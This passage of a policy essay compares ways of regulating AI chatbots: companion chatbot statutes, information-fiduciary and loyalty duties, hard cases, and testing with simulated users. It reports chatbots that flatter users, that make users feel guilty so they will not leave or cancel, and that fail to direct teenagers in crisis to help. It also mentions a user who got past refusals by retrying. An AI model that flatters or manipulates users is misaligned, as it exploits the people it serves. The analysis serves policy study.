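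Its main example is ChatGPT for Teens, which the campaign group Common Sense Media rated an "unacceptable risk" in October. In conversations about suicide, eating disorders and impaired reality, the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks a duty of care with required risk assessments would probably have caught this before release. Most of that benefit would have come from the required testing, and a specific rule could require the same tests. A duty of care adds more when nobody has yet thought of the test that is needed. But this duty would protect only minors, so it would not help Claire or Martin.

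Several federal proposals were under discussion in 2026:

| Proposal | Main approach to chatbots | Stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bans minors from AI companions and requires age checks | Introduced |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Reminders and crisis policies for minors, a four-year study, and a block on state laws covering the same matters | Introduced |
| KIDS Act | Disclosure, crisis resources and break reminders after three hours | Passed the House |
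| SAFE KIDS Act | A framework for child safety, privacy and parental control | Introduced in June |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws | Draft in September |

JCOTS summarises the first three, and none of its summaries mentions a duty of care. Concern about children relying on chatbots for emotional support prompted the SAFE KIDS Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the negotiators' draft did include a duty of care. Whether it would help chatbot users depends on which harms it covers. If the duty is aimed at catastrophes and the draft also overrides state laws, a child in New York could have less protection than before.

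Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reported in June that the two chambers' social media proposals also differed over a duty of care for platforms. A Senate committee later advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots, while several senators called the House's package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

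Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, objects that many bills simply reuse ideas that failed on social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and outright bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The criticism fits the GUARD Act, but it fits New York's second law less well, because rules about flattery and about remembering what users confide address chatbot behaviors that social media feeds lack.

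### China's draft on human-like AI

On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft measures on human-like interactive AI and invited comments until 25 January 2026. Wording can change after a consultation, but the draft shows how a regulator might regulate dependence itself. It covered services that imitate human personality and communication and interact with users emotionally through text, sound, images or video.

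Providers could not design chatbots to replace social interaction, control users psychologically or induce addiction. They had to be able to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were, and to intervene when they detected extreme emotions or addiction. After two hours of continuous use, they had to show a pop-up suggesting a pause. They also had to offer an easy way to leave and could not obstruct a user who wanted to go. This would rule out many of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when they said goodbye to companion apps.

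If a user explicitly spoke of suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. That trigger is narrower than an automatic estimate of risk and should produce fewer false alarms, although people also mention suicide in jokes and stories. Minors needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. A service needed a security assessment once it reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

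In Fraser and colleagues' terms, guardian consent is a lock and the security assessment is an accountability measure, but the rules on dependence and leaving are relational. The relational rules also covered adults, so the provider might well have had to intervene in Claire's six weeks of sleepless conversation about physics, if her assistant counted as human-like and emotional.

Assessing users' feelings requires surveillance, including of people who are well. The draft told providers to protect privacy during these assessments. It also required them to keep out content that endangers national security, so the same company would examine its users' feelings and police their political conversations.

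### Certainty, gaps and evasion

A provider can comply with a three-hour reminder rule without legal advice, and a parent can check in an afternoon whether the reminder appears. No general duty offers that much certainty. But a specific rule can also be vague. New York's bill does not define flattery. Under the bill, a feature is unsafe if it produces a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

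Suppose 100,000 young New Yorkers each receive 20 replies a day, and 1 reply in 10,000 flatters them, for a total of 200 flattering replies a day. If each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $5 million a day. The provider could argue that the violation is the feature, not each reply, and an attorney general would be unlikely to demand the maximum. Still, a duty of care would handle such rare failures better, because liability would depend on whether the provider could reasonably have lowered the rate.

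Specific rules miss harms and victims that the legislature did not foresee. Claire would get almost no protection from any of these American laws, because she is an adult, knows she is using a machine and never mentions suicide. She would at least have an argument under Australia's duty.

Companies can also avoid a rule by changing their products. A provider could stop its chatbot from asking unprompted emotional questions so that it falls outside New York's 2025 definition, or start a new session every two hours and fifty minutes to avoid the reminder. Neither change would make users safer or help the provider under a general duty, which companies are more likely to resist by disputing what was reasonable.

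California's SB 243 states that its obligations are "cumulative" and do not relieve an operator of duties under other law. Families can therefore still sue a provider for negligence over what its chatbot said, even if the provider showed every required reminder and published its suicide protocol.

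## Proposals for a duty of loyalty or an open-ended duty of care

A provider can show every reminder that the companion chatbot laws in California and New York require and still train its chatbot to flatter users so that they renew their subscriptions. Some scholars would forbid this by requiring providers to be loyal to their users. Others want a duty of care that isn't limited to a list of harms. Either duty would cover conduct that those laws miss, but it is hard to say what either would require when a chatbot changes somebody's beliefs.

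### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary must put another person's interests first in some matter, such as a patient's treatment or a client's lawsuit. In 2014, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed on his blog, Balkinization, that online companies should be fiduciaries for the information people give them. A company then could not use that information against a user's interests, even if it had never promised not to.

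Balkin's *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) divides the obligation into duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. Anyone who receives the information from the company would owe the same duties. If Beth told a chatbot about her break-up, its provider could not sell that fact to a company that wanted to advertise diet pills to unhappy girls. American law already limits what doctors and lawyers may do with people's secrets, and Balkin (2015) hoped that courts would accept similar limits on technology companies despite the First Amendment.

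### Users and shareholders

Lina Khan and David Pozen set out the best-known objections in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, using Facebook as their example. Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. A less addictive site would probably earn less from advertising. Khan and Pozen doubt that anyone could settle this conflict in users' favour without dismantling the advertising business. If that business stayed intact, the duty to users would shrink until it required little of the company. They consider the First Amendment benefit "probably chimerical", and worry that a weak duty with an impressive name would displace reforms aimed at the companies' dominance.

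Balkin replied in 2020 that the duty is "fully consistent" with what managers owe shareholders, that it would transform business models, and that competition law should change as well. Tuch (2021) gives the legal reasoning in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. Under the Delaware law that Khan and Pozen rely on, directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Balkin's duty would bind the company itself, so nobody would owe both. Directors must also keep the company within the law, so if the law required loyalty to users, they would be doing their job by complying, even if profits fell. Goldman Sachs, for example, often acts as a fiduciary for customers while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders.

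This answers the legal objection but not the commercial one. Suppose a companion app earns an extra $20 million a year because its characters sound hurt when users leave. The directors could lawfully give up that income, but they would have a strong financial reason to interpret the duty narrowly. Tuch accepts that strict duties might force some businesses to make major changes, and thinks those changes could be desirable.

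Khan and Pozen also argued that Facebook is unlike a doctor because it supplies a network, not expert judgement about an individual. That objection is weaker for chatbots. Claire, for example, asked her assistant to judge her physics, and it did. Many chatbot users also pay for the service themselves, so advertisers are not the only customers. But subscriptions create their own conflict of interest. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, point out that users of companion apps must keep paying to keep the relationship. The provider therefore profits directly from their reliance on it.

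### Why a chatbot's provider might owe loyalty

Balkin's duty depends on the data a company collects. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Jacob Erickson of Vassar College bases the duty on design instead, arguing that a company that makes its chatbot behave like a human adviser should accept an adviser's responsibilities. The difference matters for a chatbot that keeps no records, because its provider has little data to misuse but people may trust its advice just as much. Under Erickson's proposal, a chatbot that gave advice on business loans would have to disclose any funding its platform had received from payday lenders.

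Erickson expects critics to object that a chatbot is a tool and that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. He answers that the companies would owe the duty, and that no hammer offers personal guidance on every part of someone's life.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives a fuller argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider has continuing control over things that matter to users' welfare, such as the chatbot's personality, its memory and how it responds to a crisis.
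2. Users cannot protect themselves, because they cannot inspect the training or the monitoring.
3. Users rely on the provider more as they confide more.
4. By building a chatbot that seems attentive and concerned for them, the provider undertakes to act in their interests.
5. Someone who gives such an undertaking, and on whom others reasonably rely, is a fiduciary.

The first three premises are true of many people who use an assistant for months. As Lange accepts, they are not enough by themselves, since employers control much that matters to their staff without being their fiduciaries. The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise. Lange notes that the law can find an undertaking in a party's conduct even where the contract denies it. But a waiter may also be attentive and concerned without taking on a duty to advise against the expensive wine. The premise is convincing for a companion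 that promises to look after Ruby, but less so for an assistant that someone opens to fix spreadsheets. Lange would nevertheless include general-purpose assistants that people have used for months and told a lot about themselves.

If the premise holds, a duty of loyalty avoids the need to prove harm, which has troubled every negligence claim so far, because a fiduciary can be disloyal without harming anyone. In Lange's example, a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits is in breach even if the venture succeeds. A regulator could therefore act against a provider that tuned its chatbot's replies to keep people subscribed, without proving how those replies affected Beth or Claire.

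Lange's account also distinguishes between the things a company might train its chatbot to maximise. Training on measures of whether users benefited creates no conflict of interest, but training on retention or revenue is a conflict in itself. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to whether users benefited, so relying on them is a question of competence, unless the company knows that they are misleading and keeps using them because correcting the problem would reduce engagement. OpenAI's update that made its chatbot flatter users was trained partly on thumbs-up clicks, so on this view it looks careless rather than disloyal, especially as the company soon withdrew it.

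A fiduciary with a conflict of interest must remove it, keep it from affecting decisions, or give up the activity. Lange proposes separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the training, adding outside reviewers, and recording the reasons for each decision that affects users. These precautions may fail if the training maximises engagement, and in that case Lange concludes the company must stop. Some providers would then have to change what they sell, so they would still have to address the commercial conflict that Khan and Pozen described.

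The North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), a bill introduced in May 2026, would bar providers from designing chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests. It defines those as the interests "affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention". This definition identifies which interests count but not how to decide what serves them, which shows how hard it is to put loyalty into a statute. In *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), ITIF grouped an earlier North Carolina loyalty bill with measures it considered too sweeping.

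In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2022) ask whether such a duty should bind every company that collects data or only the most powerful. North Carolina's bill would cover any chatbot service with annual revenue above $100,000, or with more than 5,000 monthly American users for half the year. The threshold is low, but a small companion app can influence each of its users as much as a large one can.

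### A duty of care without a list of harms

Fraser and colleagues want providers of companion chatbots to have a general duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. Their argument rests on the provider's power. Providers profit when people rely on companion chatbots, while users, families and public services bear most of the burden when that reliance causes harm. The provider also controls the relationship, since one update can change it for everyone. Many areas of law, including employment and consumer law, place obligations on powerful parties who benefit from other people's reliance. Rules about particular harms do not address this power, because a company can use it in ways that no legislature has listed.

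Under this argument, a court would not have to find that a chatbot's tone of voice implied a promise. The duty would also cover Claire, whose sleeplessness and lost savings are not on Australia's list of harms to adults.

But it joins a duty of care and a duty of loyalty, which can lead to different results. Suppose that making the companion app's characters sound less hurt would cost $1 million in engineering and $20 million in lost renewals, and would prevent $5 million of expected harm. If lost income counts toward the burden in Hand's test, the burden is $21 million, and a provider that changes nothing has taken reasonable care. Under a strict duty of loyalty, the provider could not count income that it earns by making users feel guilty, so the burden is only $1 million and the provider has to make the change. A legislature could get this result without the word "fiduciary" by stating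 that the company may not count lost engagement as a cost.

Fraser and colleagues expect providers to object that they cannot know in advance what an open-ended duty requires. They suggest that regulators and companies develop guidance together, but that following it should not be a complete defence. Courts could also limit the duty with established ideas such as reasonableness, or unconscionability, which concerns the exploitation of someone at a serious disadvantage. Fraser and colleagues leave a full theory of the duty for later work.

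Uncertainty about what an open-ended duty requires may also lead providers to make their chatbots refuse too much. One remedy is to borrow the improvement orders of British workplace law, so that a provider could be fined for an unlisted harm only after the regulator had told it what to fix. However, the first people to suffer a new kind of harm would get little from the regulator and would still need some way to claim compensation.

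### Influence without a judge of truth

An open-ended duty might also apply to what people come to believe. If it required providers to prevent false beliefs, each company would need an official answer to every disputed question, and the regulator would need its own answers to check the company's. Courts decide what is true in particular disputes, such as defamation cases, after hearing both sides, but a regulator would have to supervise millions of private conversations, and a government could use that power against its critics. Leaving the decision to companies is not much safer, because one company's mistake would affect everybody who used its chatbot.

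A duty of accuracy could avoid most of this by focusing on whether the chatbot had grounds for what it asserted. An inspector can check whether a cited study exists, whether a quoted figure matches its source, and whether the chatbot expressed certainty about something it could not know, such as what Beth's boyfriend felt. If the chatbot gives 1,000 checkable answers with 90% confidence in each, about 900 should be right. These checks don't settle contested questions of value or prevent a chatbot from misleading someone with carefully chosen facts, which still had a measurable effect in the conspiracy trials.

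Another possibility is a duty about the means of influence, requiring providers to take reasonable care that their chatbots do not change people's minds by inventing evidence, hiding a purpose, making them feel guilty or exploiting distress. The regulator would not have to decide whether the conclusion was true, except where evidence was invented. North Carolina's bill has a "duty of loyalty in influence" that instead forbids providers to influence users to achieve results against their best interests, so somebody would have to decide which results those were. A rule about means is safer, but it would not cover most of the persuasion in the experiments, which came mainly from the number of claims.

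Lawmakers could instead require providers to measure how far each version of their chatbots moves people's opinions on a range of subjects, including when nobody has asked the chatbot to persuade them, and to publish the results. This would reveal influence that the companies had not intended. But measuring how much opinions change does not show whether they changed for the better, and whoever chooses the subjects can influence the results.

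### Four hard cases

Suppose a man who has smoked for twenty years asks a chatbot to persuade him to quit. A duty to minimise influence would prevent what he wants, and a published score for persuasiveness would make the best stop-smoking chatbot look the most dangerous. Requiring accuracy is reasonable, because the chatbot has enough true things to tell him without exaggerating the risks. The rule about means of persuasion is harder to apply, because he might ask the chatbot to make him feel guilty whenever he admits to smoking. A sensible rule would let him choose that method openly and cancel it at any time, but would not let a companion chatbot use guilt to keep him talking when he hasn't agreed to it.

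A month later he gives up trying and asks which cigarettes are cheapest. Loyalty to his best interests need not mean refusing to answer. Erickson discusses a similar request, for advice on the best vape, and concludes that a fiduciary could give the information and warn of the risks. Erickson would consider how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is immediate or builds up slowly, and whether it falls on other people. Doctors are fiduciaries too, and they do not confiscate their patients' cigarettes. A legislature that adopts a duty of loyalty should state in the statute that the duty does not require refusing such requests, because otherwise a cautious company will treat every unhealthy choice as a legal risk.

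Suppose a user falsely believes that aircraft are spraying chemicals to control the population. He wants more evidence and has not asked anyone to change his mind. A duty of accuracy works well here. The chatbot may explain what believers claim and why, but the provider must take reasonable care that it does not invent a laboratory report. The regulator can check whether a report exists without ruling on the theory. That restraint matters because some conspiracies are real, and a chatbot trained to lower belief in every conspiracy theory would have misled people about Watergate in 1972.

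A provider would violate a duty about how chatbots influence users if its chatbot gently corrected a user's belief in a false theory over several months without telling him. This holds even though the chatbot's conclusion is true, because the user could not weigh an argument he did not know anyone was making. The chatbot can disagree with him openly. A test of influence would record a large effect whether a chatbot talked people out of the theory or into it, so the regulator would also need to check whether the chatbot's claims were accurate.

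A voter who asks a chatbot for the best case for one candidate wants a one-sided answer, and a rule requiring balance in every reply would frustrate her. No regulator should decide which vote is in her best interests, so a duty about influence should not depend on the phrase "best interests". It would be enough for the chatbot to make clear that it is arguing one side, and to leave out advocacy when she asks a neutral question about how to register to vote.

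Testing is most useful here. An inspector could ask a chatbot for the best argument for each candidate a thousand times and compare the refusals, the length of the answers and the share of false claims. Earlier trials found that chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates. But a rule that both arguments must be equally persuasive would be a mistake. One candidate may have better evidence on the economy, and the provider could then make the arguments equally persuasive only by weakening one or exaggerating the other.

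If a widow gives a chatbot her late husband's letters and asks it to speak as him, almost everything it then tells her about itself will be false. A crude duty of accuracy would forbid the conversation, even though she is not deceived. Voinea and colleagues treat such conversations as make-believe, and quote someone who used a chatbot to imitate a dead person: "I just wanted to pretend it was really him". A duty of accuracy should therefore allow fiction that the user knowingly requests.

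The fiction becomes risky when she asks whether her husband had forgiven her for an old quarrel. The chatbot can answer yes in his style, and she may come to remember that as something he told her. A careful provider could have the chatbot step out of the role for such a question and say that it does not know, perhaps pointing her to a relevant letter. The rule about means covers a worse danger. If the chatbot, speaking as her husband, begs her not to cancel the subscription, the provider is using her grief to sell to her, whatever she agreed to at the beginning.

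North Carolina's bill would protect the widow clumsily. It would require her to confirm, at the start of every new interaction, that she understood the chatbot was not human and was "incapable of experiencing emotions such as love or lust". Some users need to be told that, but the widow already knows the conversation is imaginary and would still have to click past the notice every evening.

### People who value their companions

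In November 2025 Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for four months to five years. The companies' attempts to protect users had hurt several of them. One "felt stigmatized just for having a feeling" after ChatGPT moved them to a more cautious mode. Another described a change of model as having a companion "ripped out of my arms". These users would have reason to fear a duty that rewarded providers for treating attachment as an illness.

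Yet the interviewees as a group rejected deregulation as well as bans. Some worried about their own dependence, and some complained that developers dismissed reports of unwanted sexual or violent content. The researchers recruited them from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, so the group probably leaves out people who had quit or been badly hurt. The interviews are still good evidence that a duty of care has to protect users from harm caused by the relationship and also stop providers from damaging it.

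Under Lange's proposals, a provider would give notice of major changes, phase them in, and preserve users' history, in a portable form where possible. The widow would then have time to say goodbye, or to move the letters and conversations elsewhere.

The same concern should affect how lawmakers define dependence. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model for legislators, treats distress at the prospect of losing access to a chatbot as one sign of emotional dependence. The widow would show that sign, and so would many people who benefit from their companion chatbots. For adults, the model bill only requires providers to assess the risk and publish the results. If providers know or should know that a user is under 18, they must also disable features that pose an unreasonable risk of dependence. EPIC (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced a federal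 version in July.

### Testing with simulated users

An inspector can use software to play the widow, the smoker or Beth, simulate months of conversation in a few hours, and repeat the test for every new version of the chatbot. North Carolina's bill would let officials test licensed health chatbots "in various scenarios". These simulations put no real users at risk, and the inspector can change one detail at a time, such as the user's age, to see what difference it makes.

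Tests can easily miss rare failures. If 3,000 independent simulated conversations produce no failures, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A service with a million such conversations a week might then have up to 1,000 failures a week. Tests can also miss failures if the simulated user is scripted to give up too soon. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues got past refusals by pressing the retry button, sometimes succeeding on the fifth attempt. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed 67% of the time, but a simulated user who accepts the first refusal will find the problem in only 20% of runs.

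Companies can also prepare for a test if they know what is in it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A regulator should therefore keep some of its test scenarios secret and replace them often. Even then, the test cannot measure how a reply affects someone who is actually grieving.

### Comparing versions on real people

To measure effects, a provider can randomly assign consenting users to two versions of a chatbot and compare them later. The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the regulator wants to detect. For the standard 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a common approximation is:

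people per version ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

In the trial on basic income, opinions had a standard deviation of about 34 points. Detecting a 12-point difference between two versions would take about 130 people per version, and detecting a 1-point difference would take about 18,500 per version. A large provider could manage a test of that size, but a small one might not.

Detecting rare harms requires still larger groups. If one version raised the share of users showing signs of strong attachment from 0.15% to 0.20%, a similar calculation suggests that detecting the increase would take about 110,000 people per version. An average can also hide a few people who become much worse. If both versions flatter everyone equally, the comparison will show no difference, so the regulator should require a third group that uses a plainer chatbot or none.

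A company also cannot ethically assign people to a version that it expects to make them delusional. North Carolina's bill would require controlled trials to show that health chatbots are effective, but a trial designed to show that a chatbot relieves anxiety may be too short or too small to reveal that people become dependent on it.

### Records that protect privacy

Real conversations show what simulations leave out, including unexpected ways people use a chatbot. The regulator can learn from these conversations without reading them. Software inside the company can count those that show signs of dependence and add a small random number to each total before releasing it, so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is included. If the random number is usually between −10 and 10, it barely affects a count of 1,500 but can overwhelm a count of 12. The method therefore protects individuals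 but also hides problems in small groups, such as speakers of a language that few users share. Any mistakes the software makes in recognizing dependence will also affect the counts.

Privacy rules can conflict with safety rules. North Carolina's bill would make providers remove identifying details before storing conversations, and it lists removing context and timestamps as one method. Without timestamps, nobody could see that Beth's conversations had moved later into the night. The bill also permits replacing names with pseudonyms, which would keep her sessions linked to each other, but what she confided over two weeks about Jess and the party might still identify her.

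The model bill would instead generally bar providers from keeping chat logs for more than five years, let users download their own logs, and require companies to publish safety figures at least every quarter, using measures set by the attorney general. Government bodies would need a wiretap warrant to compel access to the logs. This requirement is a valuable protection against the police, but as worded it also applies to the regulator, which would have to rely on the companies' figures or ask users to donate their logs.

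Lange proposes letting independent reviewers with no commercial tie to the company examine its training data, monitoring systems and estimates of what monitoring would cost, and publish their findings. Reviewers would also need internal records of why the company made each change, because a duty of loyalty concerns the company's reasons, which chat logs don't show.

Even a complete log ends when the user closes the app. It would show that the smoker promised to quit, but a researcher would have to contact him, with his consent, to find out whether he quit.
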